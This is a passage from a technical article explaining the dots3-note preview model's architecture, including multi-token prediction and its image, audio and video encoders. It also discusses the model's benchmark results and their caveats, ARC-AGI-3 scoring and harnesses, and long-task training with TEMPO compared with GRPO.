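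The selection evidently does not have to be perfect. But the same poor selection that ruined the results on LongBench v2 barely affected those on LongBench, so a good score on one long-text test does not prove that a model finds all the relevant parts of a text. The experiment also compared DSA only with forms of DSA that need less compute, so it does not show how much worse the original selection performs than full attention.

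Anyone with enough hardware could test whether dots3-note preview's indexer misses relevant text. SGLang's guide includes a setting that turns off the indexer's selection, so that the 13 layers read the whole text. If the model answered questions about long documents better with the selection off, that would suggest the indexer was missing relevant text. A worse result would be harder to interpret, because a model trained with 2,048 tokens at a time may perform poorly with 500,000.

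### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally writes one token per pass through the network, because each token depends on the one before. Most of that time goes into fetching parameters from memory, not arithmetic, so handling a few tokens in one pass takes little longer than handling one. Multi-token prediction (MTP) makes this possible by guessing upcoming tokens.

dots3-note preview has one extra layer for the purpose, with 1.13 billion parameters. That is too small for another set of 257 experts, which alone would need 6 billion. The layer uses sliding-window attention and shares the main network's output table, according to SGLang's guide, and the recommended settings have it draft three tokens at a time.

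Suppose the main network has just written "Hangzhou" in the example. The process then continues as follows:

1. The MTP layer takes the main network's latest result and guesses the next token, "near".
2. It runs again on its own output and guesses "West", then a third time and guesses "Lake".
3. The main network processes the draft in a single pass and works out what it would have written at each position.
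4. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one the main network rejects, and puts the main network's own choice in its place.

If the main network would have written "West Street", the pass still produces three tokens: "near" and "West" from the draft, and "Street" as the correction. If all three guesses are right, the main network adds a fourth token of its own. A bad draft wastes some time but does not make the answer worse, because nothing gets through without the main network's approval. (When the model picks its tokens partly at random, as it usually does, the software needs a slightly more complicated rule for accepting guesses, but the probabilities of the final text can stay the same.)

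If each guess is right with probability $a$, independently of the others, one pass produces on average

$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3$$

tokens. That is 1.9 tokens if half the guesses are right and almost 3 if 80 per cent are. The model card says that drafting can cut the time per token by more than half. For that, a pass must produce more than two tokens on average, so at least 54 per cent of the guesses have to be right, or more once the time for drafting and checking is included. This seems plausible for predictable text such as program code.

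A mixture-of-experts model benefits somewhat less than a dense model would from checking four tokens in one pass. Each token uses eight routed experts per layer, and the four tokens can all use different ones, so the hardware may have to fetch as many as 32 instead of eight.

### How images, sound and video get in

The layers described so far work on vectors, which can come from images as well as words. When a prompt includes a picture, the software puts placeholders in the text where the picture belongs. The vision encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which replace the placeholders. The language model then processes them much like any other tokens. If the prompt is a floor plan followed by "Where would a sofa fit?", the vector for "sofa" can draw on the vectors for the living room through ordinary attention.

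The vision encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and processes them as a language model processes tokens. Unusually, it is itself a mixture of experts, using 1.2 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. The image-reading component of the lab's earlier dots.vlm1 had 1.2 billion parameters in total. If both figures count the same things, dots studio has made the encoder almost six times as large without adding much computation per square, as it did with the language model.

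The audio encoder is dense and has 800 million parameters. SGLang's guide describes it as derived from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The encoder gives the language model vectors instead of a transcript, so tone of voice, music and background noise can reach the language model along with the words. JANGQ-AI found that its compressed version of the model could describe a synthetic tone, which a transcript would have left out.

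vLLM-Ascend's *Dots3 Note*, a guide for running the model on Huawei's processors, provides a check on the encoders' sizes. Loading the vision encoder added about 12.5 GB to each processor and the audio encoder 1.62 GB. At two bytes per parameter, this corresponds to between 6.3 and 6.7 billion parameters for vision, depending on which definition of a gigabyte the measurement used, and a little over 800 million for audio. Both are close to the published figures.

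The model processes video with its vision and audio encoders, without a separate video encoder. The software picks individual frames, sends them through the vision encoder like photographs, and cuts the soundtrack into segments for the audio encoder. It then arranges frames, sound and timestamps in order, so that the model can connect speech with what is on screen at that moment. SGLang's developers copied this procedure from training because a simpler one that took frames at regular intervals would give the model its input in a different order from the one used in training.

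The pictures and sound of each video must together fit into 131,072 tokens by default, a quarter of the context window. For a two-hour film, that is about 18 tokens per second. dots studio's model card does not give the number of tokens per frame, but if it were 256, the budget would cover at most 512 frames, with no room left for sound. That is one frame every 14 seconds, so a goal in a football match could fall between two frames.

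The choice of frames also depends on the wording of the question, because the software uses both the video and that wording to seed its random sampling. The same question about the same video always gets the same frames, but rephrasing it can change them. If the soundtrack would exceed the budget, the software leaves it out and processes only the pictures. The model may then answer a question about what a speaker said in a long recording without having received any of the audio, unless the user raises the budget or cuts the recording into shorter pieces.

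## How does it compare with other models?

By dots studio's own figures, dots3-note preview is unusually good at abstract puzzles and following precise instructions. It is clearly weaker than the best large models at long programming tasks and tasks involving many different tools. No independent organisation appears to have published a standard benchmark score for it by early December 2026, so the lab's own tests are almost the only evidence.

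dots studio published its results in two charts, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for images, documents, audio and video. Van Weelie lists the rivals the lab chose. Six are Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, Tencent's HY3, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 turbo and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek V4. The other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These six tests allow the most direct comparison (all scores are percentages):

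| Test | What the model has to do | dots3-note preview | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Find the rule behind a puzzle with coloured grids | 81.4 | Opus 4.8: 72.1; Kimi K3: 60.4; GLM 5.2: 22.8 |
| IFBench | Obey exact rules about the form of an answer | 80.4 | Opus 4.8: 62.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 52.6 | Opus 4.8: 57.9; Kimi K3: 56.0; GPT-5.5: 52.2 |
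| SWE-bench Pro | Make larger changes to real software | 61 | Opus 4.8: 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs on a command line | 75.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3; GLM 5.2: 81 |
| Toolathlon Verified | Complete tasks that involve several applications | 55.6 | Kimi K3: 76.5 |

The rivals' scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a list that draws mostly on developers' own announcements. The other scores are from dots studio.

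### Puzzles, exam questions and instructions

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule, for example that every shape slides towards the red line. The model has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised facts help little. An evaluation set has 120 puzzles, so the preview's nine-point lead over Opus 4.8 amounts to about 11 puzzles.

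ARC-AGI-2 has one public evaluation set and others that are hidden. Solutions to the public puzzles have been online since 2025, and some may have ended up in training data. A lab can run only the public set by itself, so dots studio probably used that one. If the rivals' scores came from a hidden set, the comparison would unfairly favor the preview. But the effect would have to be very large to explain a 21-point lead over Kimi K3, and the preview also beat both closed models on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles are interactive games.

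Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) presented it in Nature, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Labs report two kinds of score, one for a model without tools and one for a model that can search the web or run programs. According to LLM Reference, tools raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 42.7 to 60.0 and V4 Flash's from 37.8 to 51.5. SemiAnalysis's inference dashboard lists Kimi K3 at 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them.

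The preview's 52.6 is almost certainly a score with tools. If it were a score without tools, it would be nine points above Kimi K3's, and a typical gain from tools would take the preview to between 65 and 70. No other model on LLM Reference's list had scored that high before late October, and rednote would be unlikely to leave such a result out of its press release. As a score with tools, 52.6 is respectable and level with GPT-5.5's. On a test of 2,500 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a point in either direction.

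IFBench tests whether a model obeys unusual but exact instructions, such as using a certain word three times or starting each sentence with the next letter of the alphabet. A program can check the results, which also makes it easy for a lab to train a model on thousands of similar instructions. dots3-note preview's 18-point lead over Opus 4.8 is large, but dots studio may have put more effort into this training than Anthropic did. IFBench is a poor guide to how well the model will follow instructions that no program can check, such as a request for a quiet hotel that isn't too far from the station.

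### Code, search and tools

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and solves it if its changes pass the project's tests. dots studio reports that the preview solved 392 of the 500 problems, or 78.4%. The preview also scored 75.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses other programming languages, so its skill is not limited to Python.

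It did less well on SWE-bench Pro, where solutions tend to be longer and to affect several files. It scored 61, eight points below Opus 4.8. The Pro score is a better indication of how the model would handle unfamiliar software, because the Python problems in SWE-bench Verified are older and better known, and their solutions have been public for years.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well a model works on a computer by typing commands, for instance to get an old program to compile or to repair a badly configured server. The preview scored 75.1 and Kimi K3 scored 88.3. The preview therefore failed 25 per cent of the tasks and Kimi K3 12 per cent, which means about twice as much work for someone who has to clean up after failed attempts. The preview is still capable for an open-weight model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, scored 56.4 according to SemiAnalysis.

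BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find on the web. A question might give several obscure details about a person, which the model has to look up and combine. dots studio reports a score of 83.3 for the preview, and van Weelie lists search among the areas where it leads.

The weakest of these results is on Toolathlon Verified, where the preview completed 55.6 per cent of the tasks, 21 points less than Kimi K3. The tasks involve ordinary applications such as calendars and online shops as well as professional software, and the model often has to carry information from one to another. This weak result matters more for rednote than the deficit in programming. An assistant that plans a wedding would have to compare quotes in a spreadsheet, check a calendar and write to the florist, and Toolathlon is the test in the table closest to that kind of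 work.

The preview does best on tests where it gets all the information at the start or has to find one clear answer. It does worse when it has to change something in a complicated environment without breaking anything else. Unlike a puzzle, which needs one good idea, a command-line job may need fifty ordinary steps, any of which can go wrong. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects its mistakes will complete all fifty only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent if it gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time. A small difference in reliability per step could account for a gap like the one on Toolathlon, even between models that reason about equally well.

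### Images

rednote claims "particularly strong visual capabilities" for a model of this size. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions that require looking at a diagram, chart or photograph, dots studio reports 79.1. The version named on the model card offers ten possible answers to each question, so guessing would yield about 10.

BabyVision is meant to test visual perception with as little reliance on knowledge as possible. The model has to follow a line through a tangle, find the shape that differs slightly from the others or count blocks in a pile, all of which small children can do. The preview scored 50.0.

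A model can answer many university questions about pictures from its knowledge of chemistry or art history, once it has recognised roughly what the picture shows. Such knowledge can't make up for imprecise vision on BabyVision. A model can therefore answer four out of five university questions and still have trouble with a tangle of lines, which a person with the same university score would find easy. Both abilities are useful for rednote's purposes. A model that knows a great deal about interior design may still misread which wall of a floor plan has the door, and a score of 50 on BabyVision is a reason to check.

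MindStudio, which sells a platform for building AI agents, reports in its article *Dots.3 Note Preview* that the second chart compares the preview with rivals including Google's Gemini 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus, and places it at or near the top. However, Gemini 3 dates from November 2025, nine months before dots studio published the comparison.

### Does it match models several times its size?

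In its press release, rednote claims that the preview can match or beat models with several times its parameter count "across multiple reasoning and agent tasks". Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so the claim can be tested only against other open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the preview, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, which also describes Kimi K3 as the closest that open models have come to the state of the art since Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about six times as large as the preview, and GLM 5.2 is almost three times as large.

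For reasoning, the claim holds on ARC-AGI-2, where the preview beat Kimi K3 by 21 points and GLM 5.2 by nearly 59. On Humanity's Last Exam, it trailed Kimi K3 by 3.4 points and DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro by 7.4.

On agent tasks, Van Weelie's summary supports rednote's claim for search, but the larger models scored higher in programming and tool use. GLM 5.2 led the preview by six points on Terminal-Bench, and Kimi K3 led it by 13 points on Terminal-Bench and 21 on Toolathlon. rednote's claim is true as worded, because "multiple" tasks need not be most of them, but the preview is not on par with Kimi K3 overall.

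Matching a larger model was also less remarkable in August 2026 than it sounds. In the same week, as Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters came within one point of GLM 5.2 and the updated DeepSeek V4 Pro on that index, which combines several tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator of AI models. GLM 5.2 has 753 billion parameters, about 28 times as many as Alibaba's model, and the DeepSeek model has 1.7 trillion, about 63 times as many.

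This shows that parameter counts had become a weak guide to ability. Newer models benefit from better data and more training, and for that reason alone a large model from the spring can perform worse than a much smaller one from August. GLM 5.2 was two months old when the preview came out. The comparison does not show that the smaller model is better than dots3-note preview, which Artificial Analysis does not seem to have tested.

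### Why the scores are hard to compare

The agent scores depend on the harness as well as the model, and some companies put a lot of work into theirs. NVIDIA, for example, reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its own agent system. Van Weelie credits dots studio with disclosing its harnesses, which lets others repeat its tests, but the rivals' scores are a bigger problem.

For example, Moonshot obtained Kimi K3's 88.3 on Terminal-Bench with Kimi Code, its own programming harness, according to SemiAnalysis. The same figure appears in dots studio's chart, so the lab evidently took it from Moonshot and did not test Kimi K3 itself. Moonshot had good reason to build a harness that suits its model, so part of the 13-point gap may be due to Kimi Code.

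It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the harness. On DeepSWE, another programming test, Moonshot reports 67.5 with the Kimi Code harness and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that anyone can use. If the harness makes as little difference on Terminal-Bench, nearly all of the gap is due to the models. But the effect can vary between tests, and a harness made for programming will not change the scores on puzzles or exam questions.

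Van Weelie also found asterisks on roughly half of the rivals' scores and no explanation of them in the announcement. An asterisk can mean that the score comes from the rival's developer, who will usually have chosen favourable settings. It can also mean that the developer had published no score, so the lab ran the test itself. In that case the rival may have scored below its best, because dots studio had little reason to look for the settings that suit it. The preview's leads would be more convincing if the marked scores came from the rivals' developers.

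The chart has no note explaining the asterisk, but readers could probably work out its meaning by comparing the marked scores with those in the developers' own announcements. If they all matched, the asterisk would mean that the scores were copied from there.

Scores on some tests also depend on the judge. A program can check IFBench and SWE-bench, but answers to Humanity's Last Exam come in many forms, so labs use another AI model to decide whether each one agrees with the official answer. A lenient judge may accept an answer that is nearly right. Meta used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge its Muse Spark 1.1 model, in line with the official procedure, while another entry on LLM Reference's list used Claude Opus 4.6. Dots studio names its judge models, but that does not help much if its rivals' answers were judged by different ones.

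Web access also complicates the comparison, because the questions and answers of Humanity's Last Exam are online. Meta blocked several websites during its test, including Hugging Face, so that the model could not look up the answers. LLM Reference has no record of the harness for 11 of its 16 entries, so readers cannot tell from it whether those developers took similar precautions. The same problem affects any search test whose questions have leaked onto the web. A high BrowseComp score is more credible if the lab has checked how the model found its answers.

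Finally, names like "DeepSeek V4 Flash" can refer to more than one model. DeepSeek published a new version of Flash on 31 July, with what it called ["substantially enhanced agentic capabilities"](S8)

On Humanity's Last Exam, LLM Reference lists 45.1 for the earlier version of Flash and 51.5 for the new one, so the preview leads by 7.5 points or 1.1, depending on which version a chart shows. DeepSeek also updated V4 Pro on 13 August, one day before the preview came out, which was almost certainly too late for dots studio's comparison.

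The closed models in the comparison were not the newest, either. GPT-5.5 dates from April and Claude Opus 4.8 from May, and by mid-August their developers had released GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Comparisons with slightly older models are common because labs need time to prepare their charts, but a lead over Opus 4.8 does not show that dots3-note preview beat the best model Anthropic was selling in August.

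### Tests by other people

An independent organisation could remove most of these problems by running all the models under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such attempt, an index that in version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, programming, science and general knowledge. dots3-note preview does not appear to have an entry in the index. It is also missing from LLM Reference's list for Humanity's Last Exam, although dots studio has published a score on that test.

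A tester would not need a server, since van Weelie reports that OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, offered the preview for free at launch. The silence is most likely due to a lack of interest, because the model is a preview from a lab that few people outside China know, and stronger open-weight models were already available.

There are only a handful of informal trials. MindStudio describes one in which the preview was given the login details for an Amazon cloud account and asked to set up a virtual server. Working in an agent framework called Hermes, it found the right commands, started the server, opened a port for remote access and later deleted everything on request. In another, it turned a screenshot of a restaurant's website into a working page and chose suitable colours for each type of food.

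In a third trial, the preview was asked for a pet name in dozens of languages. It did well in the major ones, but it reused its Urdu translation for a related language and left one term untranslated. It pointed out some of these gaps itself.

These trials show that the model can do useful work outside dots studio's own test environment. Each covers a single attempt, so they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds, and no other model attempted the same tasks. Setting up a cloud server is also one of the best-documented tasks in computing.

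MindStudio's article is also unreliable on some details. It says the preview has the fewest active parameters of the models compared, but DeepSeek V4 Flash has fewer.

### Its standing in December 2026

Humanity's Last Exam shows most clearly how the field has moved since August, because so many developers report a score with tools. The preview's 52.6 would rank eleventh of 17 if added to LLM Reference's late-October list. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, leads with 70.0. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, scores 62.1.

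Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, so the gap between the preview and the best open-weight score on the list grew from about seven points in mid-August to more than 17 in October. Moonshot gained 14 points between Kimi K3 and its successor in roughly three months, while dots studio released nothing newer. The preview's strongest result, on ARC-AGI-2, may have held up better, but it was a lead over models from the spring and early summer and doesn't show that the preview also beats their successors.

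Comparing the preview with models of similar size is fairer, because people usually choose a 280-billion-parameter model for its lower running costs. rednote ranks it "among the leading Chinese models of comparable size". DeepSeek V4 Flash is the closest in size, and the two score almost the same on Humanity's Last Exam if the comparison uses Flash's 31 July version.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 is another obvious candidate, though van Weelie does not list it among the rivals. It has 310 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, so it needs about as much computation per token as the preview and slightly more memory. Anyone choosing between the two would do best to try both on a few dozen of their own tasks, in the same harness, and count how many each finishes.

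## Can it learn the rules of an unfamiliar game?

dots3-note preview can learn some unfamiliar games, but it is far behind the best closed models. The main test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. dots studio reports a score of 6.9 per cent, compared with 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4 for GPT-5.5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has not published a score for the preview. By November 2026 its highest scores for other models were close to 100 per cent.

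### How the games work

According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the board stays still until the next move. An AI model gets a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It is told which actions are available, but not what they do or what counts as winning.

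In one game, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to reproduce the small picture in the top left corner. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine rules from earlier levels.

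The 135 games are divided into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test AI companies' models and keeps another 55 fully private for its yearly competition. The hidden games are harder and deliberately rely on different rules, so practice on the public games should be of limited help.

ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each one finished it. But according to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, testers finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

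### How the score works

A player gets more points for solving a level in fewer actions. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first try. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains, the score for level $l$ is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

where $h_l$ is the human number of actions and $a_l$ the AI's. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Reasoning and tool calls are free, because only moves in the game count. (The equation in the technical report squares the cap too, which would allow 1.32, but its text also gives 1.15 as the maximum.)

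Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first fraction prevents a very efficient start from making up for levels the model never solved. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

This example uses invented numbers for a game with six levels:

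| Level (and weight) | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 0.0625 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 30 | Not solved after 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.69 and the weights to 21, so the game score is 1.69/21, or 8 per cent. The AI solved three of the six levels, and would have scored 28.6 per cent if it had matched human efficiency on them. It stopped at 150 actions on level 4 because ARC Prize ends an official run after five times the human number of actions.

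The model could therefore have scored 6.9 per cent by solving the first levels of many games slowly, or by finishing a few games about as efficiently as people and failing at the rest. Most people score well below 100. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### What the preview scored

The scores for the two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, come from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, and Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* mentioned 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 before dots studio released the preview. dots studio most likely copied both scores.

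The origin of the 6.9 is less clear. van Weelie describes it as a score on "the official ARC AGI 3", but ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November, has no ARC-AGI-3 score for the preview. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, anyone can use the foundation's test software to play the available games and receive what it calls an official scorecard, which may explain the discrepancy. The 6.9 is therefore probably a percentage score on the 25 public games, from a test run with ARC Prize's software but not by ARC Prize.

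If the preview was scored on the public games, the comparison favours it, because those games are easier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 on the public games and 7.8 on the semi-private ones with the same harness. If the preview's score fell by the same proportion, it would get about 4 on the semi-private games, still more than twice Opus 4.8's score, but Opus 4.8 could hardly play the games. Two newer closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had done better before the preview came out. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

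ARC Prize's table lists an independent score of 76.8 per cent for the preview on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 4.6 points lower than dots studio's own result. The model's strongest result holds up in outside testing, though its lead over Kimi K3 shrinks from 21 points to about 16.

dots studio also published a chart that compares ARC-AGI-3 scores with costs. It shows the preview at about 0.35 for less than 500 dollars, with Opus 4.8 scoring higher. If 0.35 were a percentage, it would be only a twentieth of the 6.9 that dots studio reports elsewhere. More likely the chart uses a scale from 0 to 1, and the preview scored about 35 per cent. Neither model has an official score anywhere near that, so the chart presumably shows public games played in a harness with better memory.

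On that reading, the two results are compatible even though they rank the models differently. The preview leads when both models have little help, but Opus 4.8 gains more from the harness and overtakes it. The preview's advantage in the chart is then its lower price. For comparison, ARC Prize's run of GPT-5.5 cost about 10,000 dollars, though that run covered more games, and harder ones.

### Playing with a memory file

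dots studio published one run in which the preview solved six levels in 320 actions. The model formed hypotheses about the rules, revised them as it played, and wrote the rules it had worked out to a memory file. Nine of the 25 public games have exactly six levels, so this may have been a complete game. The average of 53 actions per level is not extravagant: NVIDIA's agent, which solved every public level, needed 36 on average. But a developer naturally chooses a successful run to publish.

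The memory file is useful because a long game does not fit into the context window. One board has 4,096 cells. If the harness sends it as text with one token per cell, the preview's window of 524,288 tokens can hold only 128 boards, but 320 actions produce 320 boards. A harness can save space by sending pictures or leaving out old boards, but the model may then lose the moves from which it learned a rule. A note such as "the second key rotates the container" takes about ten tokens and can replace dozens of boards.

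Notes are also useful only if the model draws the right conclusions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step which key rotated the container and which one poured, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before using the paint. GPT-5.5 treated another game as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions on rules that did not apply.

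A memory file could help with the first kind of mistake, because the model can reread both facts together. But it could make the second kind worse, since a wrong rule in the file can mislead the model for the rest of the game. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one remedy, in which the agent rates its confidence in each note from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule it has confirmed repeatedly.

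dots studio trained the preview for such tasks in thousands of new environments. The training rewarded exploration and, once a task outgrew the context window, keeping useful notes. A model that has only practised short tasks has little reason to write anything down, because it can still see everything that happened. In a long game, a note may pay off a hundred moves later. If attempts with good notes earn more reward, training makes the model more likely to write such notes in future. (dots studio also used ARC-AGI-3 to compare TEMPO, its training method for long tasks, with the older GRPO.)

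This training makes the score harder to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the ideal test to testing a person who walks into the testing centre having never heard of the games. It warns that a developer could train a model on many lookalike games, which would raise the score without making the model better at anything else. Whether the preview's score has this problem depends on how closely dots studio's environments resemble ARC Prize's. Training on varied tasks that happen to require exploration would be much less concerning than training on thousands of coloured grid puzzles.

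### How much difference a harness makes

ARC Prize originally tested all models with the same simple harness and no extra tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness handicapped models by discarding their private reasoning after every move and keeping only the move and a brief note. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, or roughly 40 boards, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

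OpenAI then let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and had the software summarise old material instead of deleting it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move.

Larger agent systems scored higher in August 2026. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system it had previously used to speed up programs for its chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier attempts, and a supervisor redirects the agent when it gets stuck. The combined system scored 100 per cent on the public games, solving all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. Prime Agent, a harness from Prime Intellect, reached 95.5 per cent.

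The 30 per cent score for Opus 5 that is usually compared with AVO's 100 per cent came from the semi-private games and a different reasoning setting. NVIDIA itself warns against treating the difference as a measure of what AVO adds. ARC Prize has published a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, so a perfect public score does not require learning. There is no suggestion that AVO did this, but only a test on hidden games could show how well it copes with rules its developers have never seen.

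An earlier experiment shows why that matters. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game it scored zero either way. The harness's developers had seen only three of the games, and their methods suited some of the unseen games much better than others.

François Chollet, who created the benchmark, does not accept harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, if it reports them and the cost.

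A low score in the simple harness shows that a model cannot learn the games efficiently when it has little memory beyond its own brief notes. The model may still be able to read the board and reason about the rules, and may solve the same game with better memory or a useful strategy. The preview's 6.9 is therefore a poor estimate of how it would do inside a well-built agent. If the 35 per cent in dots studio's cost chart measures performance inside such an agent, it is more relevant to someone building one.

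Small open models can also get surprisingly far. In June, the research group Tufa Labs won an interim prize in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a system built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, which has less than a tenth of the preview's parameters. According to ARC Prize, the model played by writing and running short Python programs, and Tufa Labs found that specially made tools only made it worse. By December the group had won the whole competition with 72.56 per cent. The preview could quite possibly do much better than 6.9 with a similar harness, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

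### The official standings in December 2026

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, the adapter raised the best score on the semi-private games from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent.

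Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports newer scores from the results that the foundation released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7 for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's own table, which does not label the harness, but the figure is too high to be the standard score. The order of the first two models depends on the harness, and the order of the preview and Opus 4.8 seems to as well.

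When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra with the adapter beat the human median on 96 per cent of levels, although the foundation had expected AI to need far more actions than people even when it solved a game.

Most smaller models have not made the same jump. On ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the same line as the preview's closest rival in size, rose from 3.26 per cent in September to 5.81 in October. If the preview's 6.9 comes from the public games and would fall to about 4 on the hidden ones, V4.1 Flash is already ahead of it.

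## How does TEMPO train a model on tasks that last for hours?

TEMPO lets a model learn from an attempt at a long task before the attempt is over. It divides the attempt into stretches called macro-steps. After each one, the model pauses to estimate how much reward remains. Training uses the change in that estimate to judge the work just done. dots studio reports that this works better than GRPO, a widely used alternative, but the evidence is two percentages in a chart caption.

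### One reward after ten hours

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely. This works well for mathematics problems, where an attempt takes minutes and a program can check the answer. Van Weelie reports that a single attempt at the tasks dots studio has in mind can take more than ten hours, and the reward comes at the end.

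The delay slows training, and a single late reward is also hard to learn from. Suppose an agent spends ten hours planning a wedding, and the plan fails because it booked the caterer for the wrong day. A reward of zero shows that something went wrong, but not which of several hundred actions caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning from Environmental Feedback* that applying the final reward to every step makes useless actions in a successful attempt more likely and useful actions in a failed attempt less likely. In the wedding example, training would discourage the agent's search for a venue even if it found an excellent one.

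Such mistakes average out over enough attempts, because useful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures. But when each attempt lasts ten hours, running enough of them takes a great deal of compute.

The reward for everyday tasks is also vague, which 字母榜 considers the real bottleneck. TEMPO does not remove this problem, because it estimates future reward and someone still has to decide what should be rewarded.

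### GRPO compares whole attempts

With GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares the results. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. The advantage measures how much better an attempt went than expected. Training makes the tokens of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and those of an attempt with a negative one less likely. If two of five attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49. The two successes get an advantage of 1.22 each and the three failures −0.82.

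GRPO is popular because it is simple and needs no second network to estimate rewards. But it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the venue search and the caterer's booking both get −0.82.

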